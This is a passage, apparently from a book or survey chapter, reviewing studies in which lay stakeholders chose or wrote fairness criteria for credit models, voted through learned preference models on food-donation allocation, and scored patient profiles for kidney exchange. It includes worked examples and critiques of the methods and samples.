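In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) also used people's choices. They wanted to describe lay people's sense of fairness, whatever its merits, by finding the standard metric closest to it. They showed people the predictions of two models, asked which model discriminated more, and looked for the metric that best fitted each person's answers. Demographic parity fitted best.

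### Explaining the metrics to the people affected

Inferring a metric from people's answers spares them the mathematics, but they never see which metric their answers supported. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) took a more direct approach in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. They built an interface that explained group metrics for a model predicting the risk of child maltreatment, and interviewed people as they used it. Luo and colleagues report in *EARN Fairness* that some preferred equalised odds and others demographic parity.

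In their own study, Luo and colleagues also had people negotiate. The 18 potential applicants had no background in AI. Each spent an hour alone with a researcher, then an hour in a team. The model predicted good or bad credit from 20 features in a German dataset and classified 76% of 200 test applicants correctly. Software explained eight fairness metrics in words and charts, and participants could click through to the individual applicants behind each figure. The software also calculated the group metrics for subgroups such as young women.

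Participants ranked their three favourite metrics. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. The last two counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Equal opportunity and equalised odds each got one first place. Demographic parity got none, though two people ranked it third.

Supporters of conditional parity wanted to compare similar applicants. One wanted to compare managers only with other managers, because mixing different jobs would introduce another kind of discrimination. Another participant objected that age affects employment and credit history, so matching applicants on those features may hide the effect of age. Supporters of counterfactual fairness liked the idea that age, gender and foreign-worker status should not affect anyone's result. Five people were wary of consistency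 because they saw no objective way to decide who counts as similar.

Participants also set thresholds, on average allowing a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups and 13 points between subgroups, and wanting a score of at least 92.4% on the individual metrics. They disagreed a lot, with the permitted gap between groups ranging from 0 to 30 points. The average for groups is a little stricter than the ten points that practitioners often allow, but the average for subgroups is looser. Some participants explained that a test covering several features at once should have more leeway.

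### How the teams agreed, and what they gave up

The researchers split people with similar preferences across teams of six, so that each team would have disagreements to discuss, though one person did not turn up. Everyone in a team had to approve its result. The researchers had planned a Borda vote for any team that could not agree, but no team needed it.

The first team worked mostly by majority vote. It dropped the three least popular metrics, then split three to three over conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. A man who favored counterfactual fairness objected that, under group metrics, a woman could get credit while he was refused, even if they had the same income and credit score. An opponent replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. The team settled on conditional parity for subgroups as the main test, with counterfactual fairness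 as a second check when an applicant complained.

In the second team, everyone explained their ranking, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They resolved the deadlock by combining metrics, with conditional parity first, then both counterfactual fairness and consistency. In the third team, two members did most of the talking during the debate. The team chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second, with subgroups covering at least age and gender.

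All three teams therefore agreed by combining metrics, which is easier than choosing between them. Some participants gave up more than others. One woman in the first team approved a result that contained none of her three preferred metrics and used subgroups, although she had wanted to compare whole groups. Sixteen of the 18 participants had ranked at least one metric that depends on who would really repay (equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalised odds or the outcome test) in their top three, but no team kept any of them. A model could pass a team's agreed test and still wrongly refuse good payers much more often in one group than in another.

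The task was to agree on metrics, so the teams also did not decide how large a gap to allow. Agreement would have been harder if the person who tolerated a 30-point gap had needed to settle on a figure with a teammate who tolerated none.

### A different metric for each feature

For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people and gave them more of the work that experts usually do. Using the same German dataset, participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, paired each with a metric and set a threshold for each pair. Sessions lasted nearly two hours. The researchers did not tell participants whether the model would have accepted them, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them.

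The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four defined fairness by which features the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan, and the software had no way to express that view. Leaving them out keeps the results coherent but also removes people who rejected the researchers' framing of the question.

Of the 20 features, all except the amount of credit requested mattered to at least one participant. Participants chose about six each. Gender and foreign-worker status came up 21 times and age 20 times, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone number, and ten chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the telephone question "nonsense". Another thought a lender should not decide that one purpose was better than another. Experts who work with this dataset often test only age, gender and foreign-worker status.

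The choices produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric:

| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality | 2 |
| Outcome test | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. One person chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional parity for gender and a custom metric for the purpose of the loan. In the child-welfare study, people mostly used the same metric for every protected feature, but they had only three metrics to choose from.

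These results are a problem for metric elicitation. The formula used by Hiranandani and colleagues contains only group error rates, so no choice of weights could represent counterfactual fairness or consistency, which compare decisions about individuals and account for 49 of the 128 pairs. Ten participants also changed their priorities during the session, although most of them moved only one feature. A person who treats gender differently from credit history could still have a stable formula with separate weights for each.

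People set strict thresholds for the most popular pairs. Those who chose counterfactual fairness for age would let the model's decision depend on age in 6% of cases on average, and those who chose equalised odds for foreign workers allowed a gap of 3.2 points. Individual thresholds ranged from 0% to 40%. These percentages are hard to compare across metrics because 5% of all decisions and a five-point gap between two groups are different amounts of unfairness.

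Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. The software recorded these metrics but could not calculate them.

### Criteria that applicants wrote themselves

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, built a tool to help people turn their own ideas of fairness into criteria that a computer could check. Eighteen people first said in their own words what fair lending meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard metrics as examples and helped them write their criteria. When the tool could not handle an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

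The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard metric unchanged, eight combined several, and six were new measures of outcomes. The largest category, 18 criteria from 12 people, was about procedure, meaning which features the model used and how much weight each had. The four people excluded from the earlier analysis may therefore have held a view of fairness that is common.

One of the new outcome measures compared foreign workers with other applicants who had asked for short loans:

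$$P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{bad},\ D \le 24,\ F=\text{yes}) = P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{bad},\ D \le 24,\ F=\text{no})$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted credit rating, $Y$ the true one, $D$ the length of the loan in months and $F$ whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The measure applies predictive equality only to short loans. Among applicants for these loans who have bad credit, foreign workers should be as likely as others to be wrongly predicted to have good credit.

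Another participant wrote rules for the weight $\omega$ that the model gives each feature:

$$\omega_{\text{history}} \neq 0,\quad \omega_{\text{savings}} \neq 0,\quad \omega_{\text{gender}} = \omega_{\text{age}} = 0,\quad \omega_{\text{history}} > \omega_f \ \text{for every other feature } f$$

So the model must use credit history and savings, ignore gender and age, and give credit history the most weight. Anyone can check which features a simple model like this one uses by reading its weights. The last rule is less clear because a feature's weight depends on its unit. Measuring a loan in thousands of marks rather than single marks makes its weight a thousand times larger without changing any decision.

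Three people independently chose to measure the share of applicants with good credit whom the model rejects, and wanted to keep it low for everyone. This measure does not compare groups, so it detects when a lender treats all its applicants equally badly, which the pairwise constraints of Jung and colleagues would not detect.

Participants did not make all the choices involved in the scoring. For procedural criteria, the tool reported the percentage of rules that the model obeyed. If a participant wrote six rules and tolerated a 20% shortfall, the model would pass even if the one rule it broke was the ban on using gender. When a participant defined a subgroup with too few real applicants, the researchers generated artificial ones to fill it.

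### Two criteria that pull apart

Every combined criterion in the study used "and", so the model had to satisfy all its parts. One participant required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i(\text{female}) = \hat{Y}_i(\text{male})\} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid \text{female}) = P(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid \text{male})$$

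The first part is the switching test for gender, and the second is demographic parity. The participant wanted a tolerance of zero but conceded that this was unlikely in practice.

A screen from the software in *I think this is fair* gives real figures for the 200 test applicants, which Luo and colleagues used to explain conditional parity:

| Time in present job | Men | Rated good | Women | Rated good |
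|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 81 | 74 (91%) | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 41 | 33 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Under 1 year or unemployed | 23 | 17 (74%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| All | 145 | 124 (86%) | 55 | 46 (84%) |

A hypothetical example of the conflict is a cruder lender that accepts everyone with at least a year in their job and refuses everyone else. It ignores gender, so its counterfactual score is 100%. But it accepts 122 of the 145 men (84%) and only 35 of the 55 women (64%), because a larger share of the women have been in their jobs for less than a year.

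The lender could close this gap by also accepting 11 of the 20 women with short employment, perhaps those with the most savings. It would then accept 46 women, or 84%. But it would have refused those 11 if they had been men. If the same share of the 23 men with short employment met the savings condition, about 13 of them would get a loan by changing their gender on the form. So 24 of 200 decisions would depend on gender, and the counterfactual score would fall to 88%.

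A lender could satisfy both criteria by accepting everybody. It might also satisfy both by ignoring length of employment and relying on features that hardly differ between men and women, but it would then lose any information that employment provides about repayment. The conflict between the criteria requires only that men and women differ in a feature the lender uses. Unlike the conflict between error rates in Amsterdam, it doesn't depend on the groups' base rates.

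A tolerance of zero makes matters worse because, with 145 men and 55 women, the two acceptance rates can be exactly equal only at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. In a dataset this size, one applicant can determine whether a strict threshold is met. In the smallest group in the table, refusing one more woman would lower the acceptance rate by almost seven points, which is more than the average tolerance for the most popular pairs.

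### How the questions shape the answers

The software may have influenced what people chose. It presented conditional statistical parity with a ready-made first-person argument that included the words "I believe this definition best aligns with my ideal definition of fairness". It also listed the strengths and limitations of each metric. The researchers did not test other wordings, so nobody knows how many of the 18 choices of conditional parity would have been the same with a more neutral description.

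Support for demographic parity varied greatly between studies. It best matched lay people's judgements in Srivastava and colleagues' study, but nobody chose it from the list in *I think this is fair*. When Luo and colleagues let people write their own criteria, two participants included it in three of them, each time alongside counterfactual fairness. Differences in the participants and decisions studied could explain some of the variation. The way people were asked may also matter, and it is not obvious which answers reflect their real views. Someone who compares two models sees who gets the favourable result, while someone who reads a list of definitions may find demographic parity crude because it ignores whether people can repay.

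Participants seem to have understood the metrics fairly well, averaging 89 out of 100 on a short test in the follow-up. Still, one participant in the earlier study thought counterfactual fairness and consistency were so closely connected that achieving one would bring about the other. But a lender that decided by the last digit of each file number would score 100% on counterfactual fairness and could still be inconsistent, approving one applicant and rejecting another who was nearly identical.

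Participants needed a lot of help to reach this level of understanding. In the two later studies, each had a researcher at hand for at least an hour and a half, which a lender with thousands of applicants could not offer. The samples were also small and unusual. Of the 30 people in *I think this is fair*, 29 had a university degree and most were under 30. The studies are good evidence that lay people can produce precise and varied criteria, but the counts are little evidence of what borrowers in general want.

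### Weighting several metrics

All three credit studies used the participants' criteria to evaluate the model, but none retrained it to meet them. It is therefore unknown how much this would reduce accuracy or whether the participants would have liked the result. Retraining on complaints does change the model, but without asking people what they want to measure.

To act on these criteria, a developer would first have to combine them. Luo and colleagues tallied the rankings from *EARN Fairness*, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional parity came first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Conditional parity's lead is fairly secure, but second place depends on the counting method, since counting only first choices would have put counterfactual fairness second. The teams also preferred counterfactual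 fairness to consistency, which only one of the three kept, while all three kept counterfactual fairness.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, go further and train the model with weights that stakeholders divide among accuracy and eight fairness metrics. The metrics result from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to treat existing differences in merit between groups as legitimate or as a product of inequality, and whether to cover everyone or only people who truly qualify. Each metric is a ratio between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, so 1 means parity and 0.8 can serve as a common threshold. This makes the metrics easier to compare than the percentages in the credit studies.

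However, some of the metrics match applicants on a score calculated from a few "fair" features, such as assets and credit score. Somebody has to decide which features are fair, and the loan applicants disagreed about that. The framework also cannot accommodate criteria like the ban on giving gender any weight.

The two versions of the crude lender show how weighting the metrics affects a person's original demand. The first has no counterfactual violations but a 20.5-point gap between men and women. The second has a 0.5-point gap, but 12% of its decisions change when the applicant's gender is changed. With equal weights, the first lender's unfairness is (0 + 20.5)/2 = 10.25 and the second's is (12 + 0.5)/2 = 6.25, so the second is rated fairer. The first is rated fairer once counterfactual fairness gets more than 62.5% of the weight.

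Metric elicitation could in principle find such a weight by asking applicants which of the two lenders they prefer. That would suit someone willing to trade one kind of unfairness for the other. But the participant who joined the two criteria with "and" wanted both met. Both lenders fail her standard, yet any weighting would still rank one above the other.

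## Allocating donated food by the votes of stakeholders' models

The loan applicants wrote detailed fairness criteria, but nobody built those criteria into a model. Researchers in Pittsburgh, working on a system for distributing donated food, built a separate model of each stakeholder's preferences. The models then voted on where each donation should go.

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that collects surplus food from shops, caterers and university dining halls. Its dispatchers match each donation with a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation, and a volunteer delivers it by car. On a busy day, one dispatcher might place more than 100 donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, an imbalance nobody had planned. In an interview for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo,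 2017), the manager who placed the food admitted that she might favour an organisation because its staff were easy to reach by phone, or because a child had smiled at her on her last visit.

The organisation wanted to spread donations more evenly and send more to places in greater need. But this can mean longer drives for volunteers, who give their own time and petrol, because donors are often in wealthier areas and the nearest recipients may be among the less needy. The staff did not know how to balance need against distance, which is partly why they were open to asking everyone involved.

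### A model of each person

Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. (A couple who took part together count as one.)

The researchers first chose which features the models could use, taking those mentioned most often in the 2017 interviews for which reliable data existed. The eight features were travel time; the number of clients a recipient serves; the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood; the weeks since the recipient's last donation; its total donations over three months; and whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have revealed clients' race, sex or age and biased the answers.

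Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get a donation. From these answers the researchers fitted a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, in which person $i$ gives a recipient with features $x$ the score

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_{i1}x_1 + \beta_{i2}x_2 + \dots + \beta_{i8}x_8$$

The weights $\beta_i$ represent that person's priorities. More complicated models, including neural networks, predicted the answers less well.

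In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. This made some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not count. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could retrain their models.

Finally, participants compared their learned model with their written rules, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the learned model and five chose the rules. For the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of a person's answers on 50 new comparisons, and the rules predicted 78%.

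Those percentages don't show which model better captures someone's values, because they only measure how well each model predicts more pairwise answers. Participants had to judge for themselves which model should vote for them. One man from a recipient organisation kept his rules even though they scored 76% and the learned model 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case choices. An employee of 412 Food Rescue wrote rules that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but she gave more weight to travel time in her comparisons because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She found the rules appealing but chose the learned model as more realistic.

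### One donation and three voters

When a donation arrives, the system removes recipients that are closed or cannot take that kind of food. Each person's model ranks the rest, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. In each ranking of $m$ recipients, the one in position $k$ gets $m-k$ points, so with three recipients the points are 2, 1 and 0. The recipient with the most points comes first.

Suppose a grocery store offers a carload of food, three recipients are open, and the models use only closeness and poverty. Closeness runs from 0 for an hour's drive to 1 for no drive, and poverty from 0 to 1 for a rate of 60%. With invented weights for three people, the scores are:

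| | Drive | Poverty rate | Employee (0.8 closeness, 0.2 poverty) | Recipient's representative (0.2, 0.8) | Volunteer (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 12 min | 12% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Shelter | 30 min | 24% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Youth club | 42 min | 48% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The employee's model scores the pantry at (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. Turning the scores into ranks gives these Borda points:

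| | Employee | Representative | Volunteer | Total, equal votes | Total, votes of 46, 24 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 111 |
| Shelter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Youth club | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 86 |

The food goes to the youth club if the groups have equal votes and to the pantry under the second set of votes. The second set comes from the project, in which Lee and colleagues asked participants how much each group should count. All but one thought that influence should depend on a group's role. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the most because staff know the whole operation. Almost everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last.

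The researchers split each group's votes evenly among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. The participants had agreed to this, but it gave the organisation that runs the system nearly half the votes. The employees' models gave far more weight to travel time and the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups' models weighted most features about equally.

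A dispatcher makes the final choice from the twelve recipients that score highest in the vote, which are shown with each group's average ranking. Participants noticed that the twelve often did not include any group's first choice. This can happen because the Borda rule gives high scores to recipients that many models rank fairly high.

### Arrow's theorem and the closed shelter

Suppose the donors, with their 11 votes, rank the youth club first, the pantry second and the shelter last. The pantry now has 122 points, the youth club 108 and the shelter 70. If the shelter then closes early, the youth club beats the pantry by 54 votes to 46. The food goes to the youth club instead of the pantry, even though nobody has changed their ranking of the two.

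The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no voting rule that turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone ranks X above Y, the group must too. The group's order of X and Y must depend only on how individuals order those two. No single person may always get their way. The Borda rule breaks the third condition, as the shelter example shows. Deciding every pair by majority vote meets the third but can produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

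Arrow's theorem does not settle which defect is least harmful, and that depends on how the rule is used. Here the voters are models that sometimes predict people's rankings wrongly, so Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for a rule that copes with such errors. They proved that the Borda rule is robust, meaning that it is likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. Rules that follow pairwise majorities are not. If the donors' model had wrongly ranked the youth club above the pantry, the true majority would favour the pantry by 57 to 43, but a majority vote among the models would pick the wrong winner. The Borda rule picks the pantry either way while all three are open. Since the learned models missed about one answer in six, this robustness is a good reason to prefer the Borda rule.

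### Strategic answers

The volunteer in the example could have got her first choice by lying. Her model ranks the youth club first and the pantry second. If she had made it rank the pantry last, the pantry would have lost 19 points and finished with 103, behind the youth club's 108. Changing the voting rule would not fully solve this problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any rule with at least three possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless the rule involves chance or lets one person decide.

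Lee and colleagues think the danger is small in their system, because the same model votes on a long series of unpredictable donations, and a lie that helps with one may backfire with the next. This is convincing for a volunteer with no fixed stake, but less so for a recipient organisation. A large pantry in a well-off suburb can tell that it gains, on average, from a model that favours size and ignores poverty, even if it cannot predict any particular donation. The researchers acknowledge that the question needs testing in real use.

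### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied combining modelled preferences in a different way, by averaging everyone's weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had used this method on 1.3 million people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Feffer and colleagues consider a population with two groups whose members all think alike within each group. The minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population. If each group's weights are an arrow of length 1, the angle $\varphi$ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree: at 90° they agree on half of all pairs of options, and at 180° on none. When both groups answer honestly, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle $\psi$, where

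$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

The minority wins a share $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed pairs. If it makes up 30% of the population and the groups agree on half of all pairs, $\psi$ is about 23° and the minority wins 26% of the disputed pairs. If the groups agree on only one pair in six, it wins 13%. A minority therefore wins a smaller share of disputed pairs than its share of the population, and it wins even less as its views move further from the majority's.

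Dishonest answers make this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing its answers. No stable outcome exists if the groups are nearly opposed and close in size. Real groups are more mixed than those in the proof, but the researchers argue that the result does not require members of a group to coordinate.

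The food project did not average weights in its votes, so these figures don't carry over directly. The Borda rule can be harsher or kinder to a minority than averaging. If only two recipients are available, a united majority wins every dispute, even when everyone votes honestly. With more recipients, a minority can win a compromise. Suppose the majority ranks X, Y, Z and the minority, with a share $\alpha$ of the votes, ranks Y, Z, X. X gets $2(1-\alpha)$ points per voter and Y gets $1+\alpha$, so the minority gets its favourite if it has more than a third of the votes. The recipient organisations have 24% of the votes, so they would fall short of that threshold if everyone else were united against them.

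Under random dictatorship, the system would draw one model at random for each donation and follow its choice. This would remove the incentive to lie and give every group influence in proportion to its votes. Feffer and colleagues cite the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. The objection seems weaker for food than for loans. A loan applicant might get only one draw, but over the 1,760 donations in the project's test data, the system would have drawn a recipient organisation's model about 420 times. A drawback is that the system would not search for a recipient that everyone finds acceptable.

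### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on those 1,760 donations, which 412 Food Rescue had placed over five months in 2018. The algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who dropped out before the final sessions. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between recipient organisations. It is 0 if all of them get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets every donation.

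| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas than the dispatchers had, and the typical trip was also shorter. This was possible because the dispatchers had been choosing recipients partly from memory, so their allocation was neither very equal nor very efficient.

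The comparison somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage. The simulation accounted for opening hours and food types, but no recipient declined a donation or failed to answer the phone, and no volunteer refused a trip. In 2017, one volunteer told the researchers that she avoided certain areas when her son was in the car. The Gini index also measures how evenly donations are spread across organisations, not across the people they serve. Among the participants' organisations, one served 20 clients a month and another served 500. If each received four carloads of 60 meals, the index would show perfect equality, but the smaller one would have 12 meals per client and the larger one about half a meal.

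The test also does not show that the voting helped. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, lower than either. A simple formula based on distance, poverty and time since the last donation might have done as well as the votes, but the researchers did not compare the two.

Participants felt that their models represented them, and all of them said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer. Their praise should be discounted somewhat because they were talking to the people who had built the algorithm, and one donor said he found it fair because he had come to trust the researchers. One volunteer accepted the result as fair but trusted 412 Food Rescue less afterwards, because the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. The models were also useful apart from the votes, because employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly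 about short drives and learned that many did not.

### Who spoke for the people who eat the food

None of the 23 participants was a client of a food pantry or shelter, although clients are the people the decisions ultimately affect. Lee and colleagues represented clients through the staff of recipient organisations, one of whom worked at an animal shelter. They explained that clients generally don't know where the food comes from or how the deliveries work, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons.

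Neither reason is very strong. In 2017, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo recruited five clients at a pantry, with the director's permission, and interviewed them for about 15 minutes each while they waited. The clients had no experience of dispatching, but they had clear views on fairness. All five thought that recipients in greater need should have a better chance of getting food. One suggested that people should vote on which features count as need. The later project did something close to this, but without asking clients.

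The staff who later stood in for clients had been less sure about favouring need. Most of the five interviewed in 2017 liked the idea at first, but three refused to rank the features that would measure need. One said she could not decide whether the hunger of someone who had been hungry for ten years mattered more than that of someone hungry for ten weeks. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo concluded that recipient organisations and volunteers mostly leaned towards giving every organisation an equal chance. These interviews are only weak evidence that staff would vote differently from their clients, because they covered so few people and all the clients came from one pantry. But the British welfare survey, which was much larger, found a similar gap, with even well-motivated outsiders misjudging what claimants wanted.

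The sample was also narrow because participants volunteered in response to an email from 412 Food Rescue, and all but one were white. In the 2017 interviews, four of the five clients were black. So was a volunteer who objected to sending food to the nearest recipient because "again we are pushed out". Someone with her experience might have weighted distance differently. Lee and colleagues recognise the problem and planned to recruit clients and minority participants next. They also note that volunteering requires a car and free time.

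Adding participants would not have removed the limits that the researchers set on the vote. The models could only rank existing recipients using the eight features. How quickly an organisation can hand out its food came up in the interviews but did not become a feature. Three of the five volunteers in 2017 thought the fairest method was to give every recipient the same chance, which a scoring model cannot express. They could come closest by putting a heavy weight on time since the last donation, which makes recipients take turns. Nobody could vote to split a donation or to guarantee each pantry a regular delivery, though several recipients had said regularity mattered as much as fairness.

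### What replaced the votes

In 2019 the researchers said their next step was to use the algorithm in the field. No published account describes the voting algorithm being used to allocate live donations. 412 Food Rescue now uses Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that the software provider Food Rescue Hero introduced some time after October 2023. The tool removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest, favoring those that are nearby and those that have waited longest. A dispatcher still chooses the recipient. Food Rescue Hero credits its research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on the voting project, but its description of the tool does not mention stakeholder models or votes.

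The tool also leaves out neighbourhood need. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include figures on food insecurity, but they were not consistently available across all the areas its partners serve. The omission matters because favouring poorer neighbourhoods was one of the few things on which all the participants' models had agreed. Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter for donations have doubled the number they receive since the launch. Some of the increase may have happened anyway, because sites chosen for having had an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one.

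A later system in Indiana also does not use votes. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform that matches lorry drivers carrying rejected food with food banks. Psomas had worked on the Pittsburgh project. The platform compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. If that food bank declines, the platform tries another.

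Under this simple rule, no driver travels more than three times the shortest route through any food bank, a guarantee that votes cannot offer. Suppose that shortest route is $a$ miles from the start to some food bank and $b$ miles on to the destination. The bank nearest to the start is at most $a$ miles away. From there the driver could go back to the start and follow the shortest route, so the whole trip is at most $a + a + a + b$, which is no more than $3(a+b)$. The same argument works from the other end. Under the researchers' assumptions about where drivers come from, the amounts of food per person are also very likely to even out over many donations. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled only 12% further than their best route on average. But Mertzanidis and colleagues decided for themselves that fairness meant equal food per food-insecure person, the kind of choice that the Pittsburgh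 project had tried to hand over to the people involved.

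## Learning from the public who should get a kidney

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) pooled the answers of 289 people into a single score for each type of patient, and used the scores to help decide who gets a transplant. The Pittsburgh project instead kept a separate model of each stakeholder and combined the models' predictions by vote.

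Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, and three or four can trade in a ring. Finding the largest possible set of trades in a big pool is too hard to do by hand, so the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries use algorithms.

Several sets of trades often give the same number of patients a kidney. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others, but not both, so one type B patient has to wait. The standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. In the US exchange, a committee sets priority weights that influence such choices, using a process that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc.

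### Eight imaginary patients

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, which facts about a patient a kidney allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and other aspects of health 44 times. Dependents came fourth, with 18. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

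The top three categories each became a feature with two possible values, giving eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of profiles and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The scores in the table are each profile's strength in the pairwise choice model, with the most popular profile set at 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen | Score |
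|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 24% | 0.011 |
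| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking lowered a patient's score more than a history of cancer did. The model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first profile over the second, since 1/(1 + 0.236) = 0.81. A score ratio shows how reliably people choose one patient over another, and almost everyone may prefer a patient for a fairly minor reason. So, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the ratio doesn't mean that people think saving the first patient is four times as important.

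The participants had also read about ordinary waiting lists, where a kidney belongs to nobody in particular. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor, and some people might think this gives all the patients an equal claim to a kidney.

### From scores to transplants

The survey never asked whether two patients with low scores matter more than one with a high score. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients, $Q$, who can get a kidney. It then solves a second problem:

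$$\max \sum_c x_c \sum_{v \in c} w_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \ge Q$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if trade $c$ goes ahead and 0 if not, $|c|$ is the number of patients in the trade, and $w_v$ is the score of patient $v$. No pair can take part in more than one trade.

The size of the scores can change which trade the algorithm prefers, even when their order stays the same. A trade between the top and bottom profiles has a total of 1.003, and one between the second and third has 0.339, so the algorithm prefers the trade between the top and bottom. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores that fell from 1 to 0.993 in the same order. With those, the trade between the second and third profiles has the higher total, 1.997 compared with 1.993. But such changes must have been rare or balanced each other out, because in simulation the algorithm matched patients with each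 profile at very similar rates under both sets of scores.

The simulations covered five years of daily matching and were repeated 20 times. The standard algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom profile.

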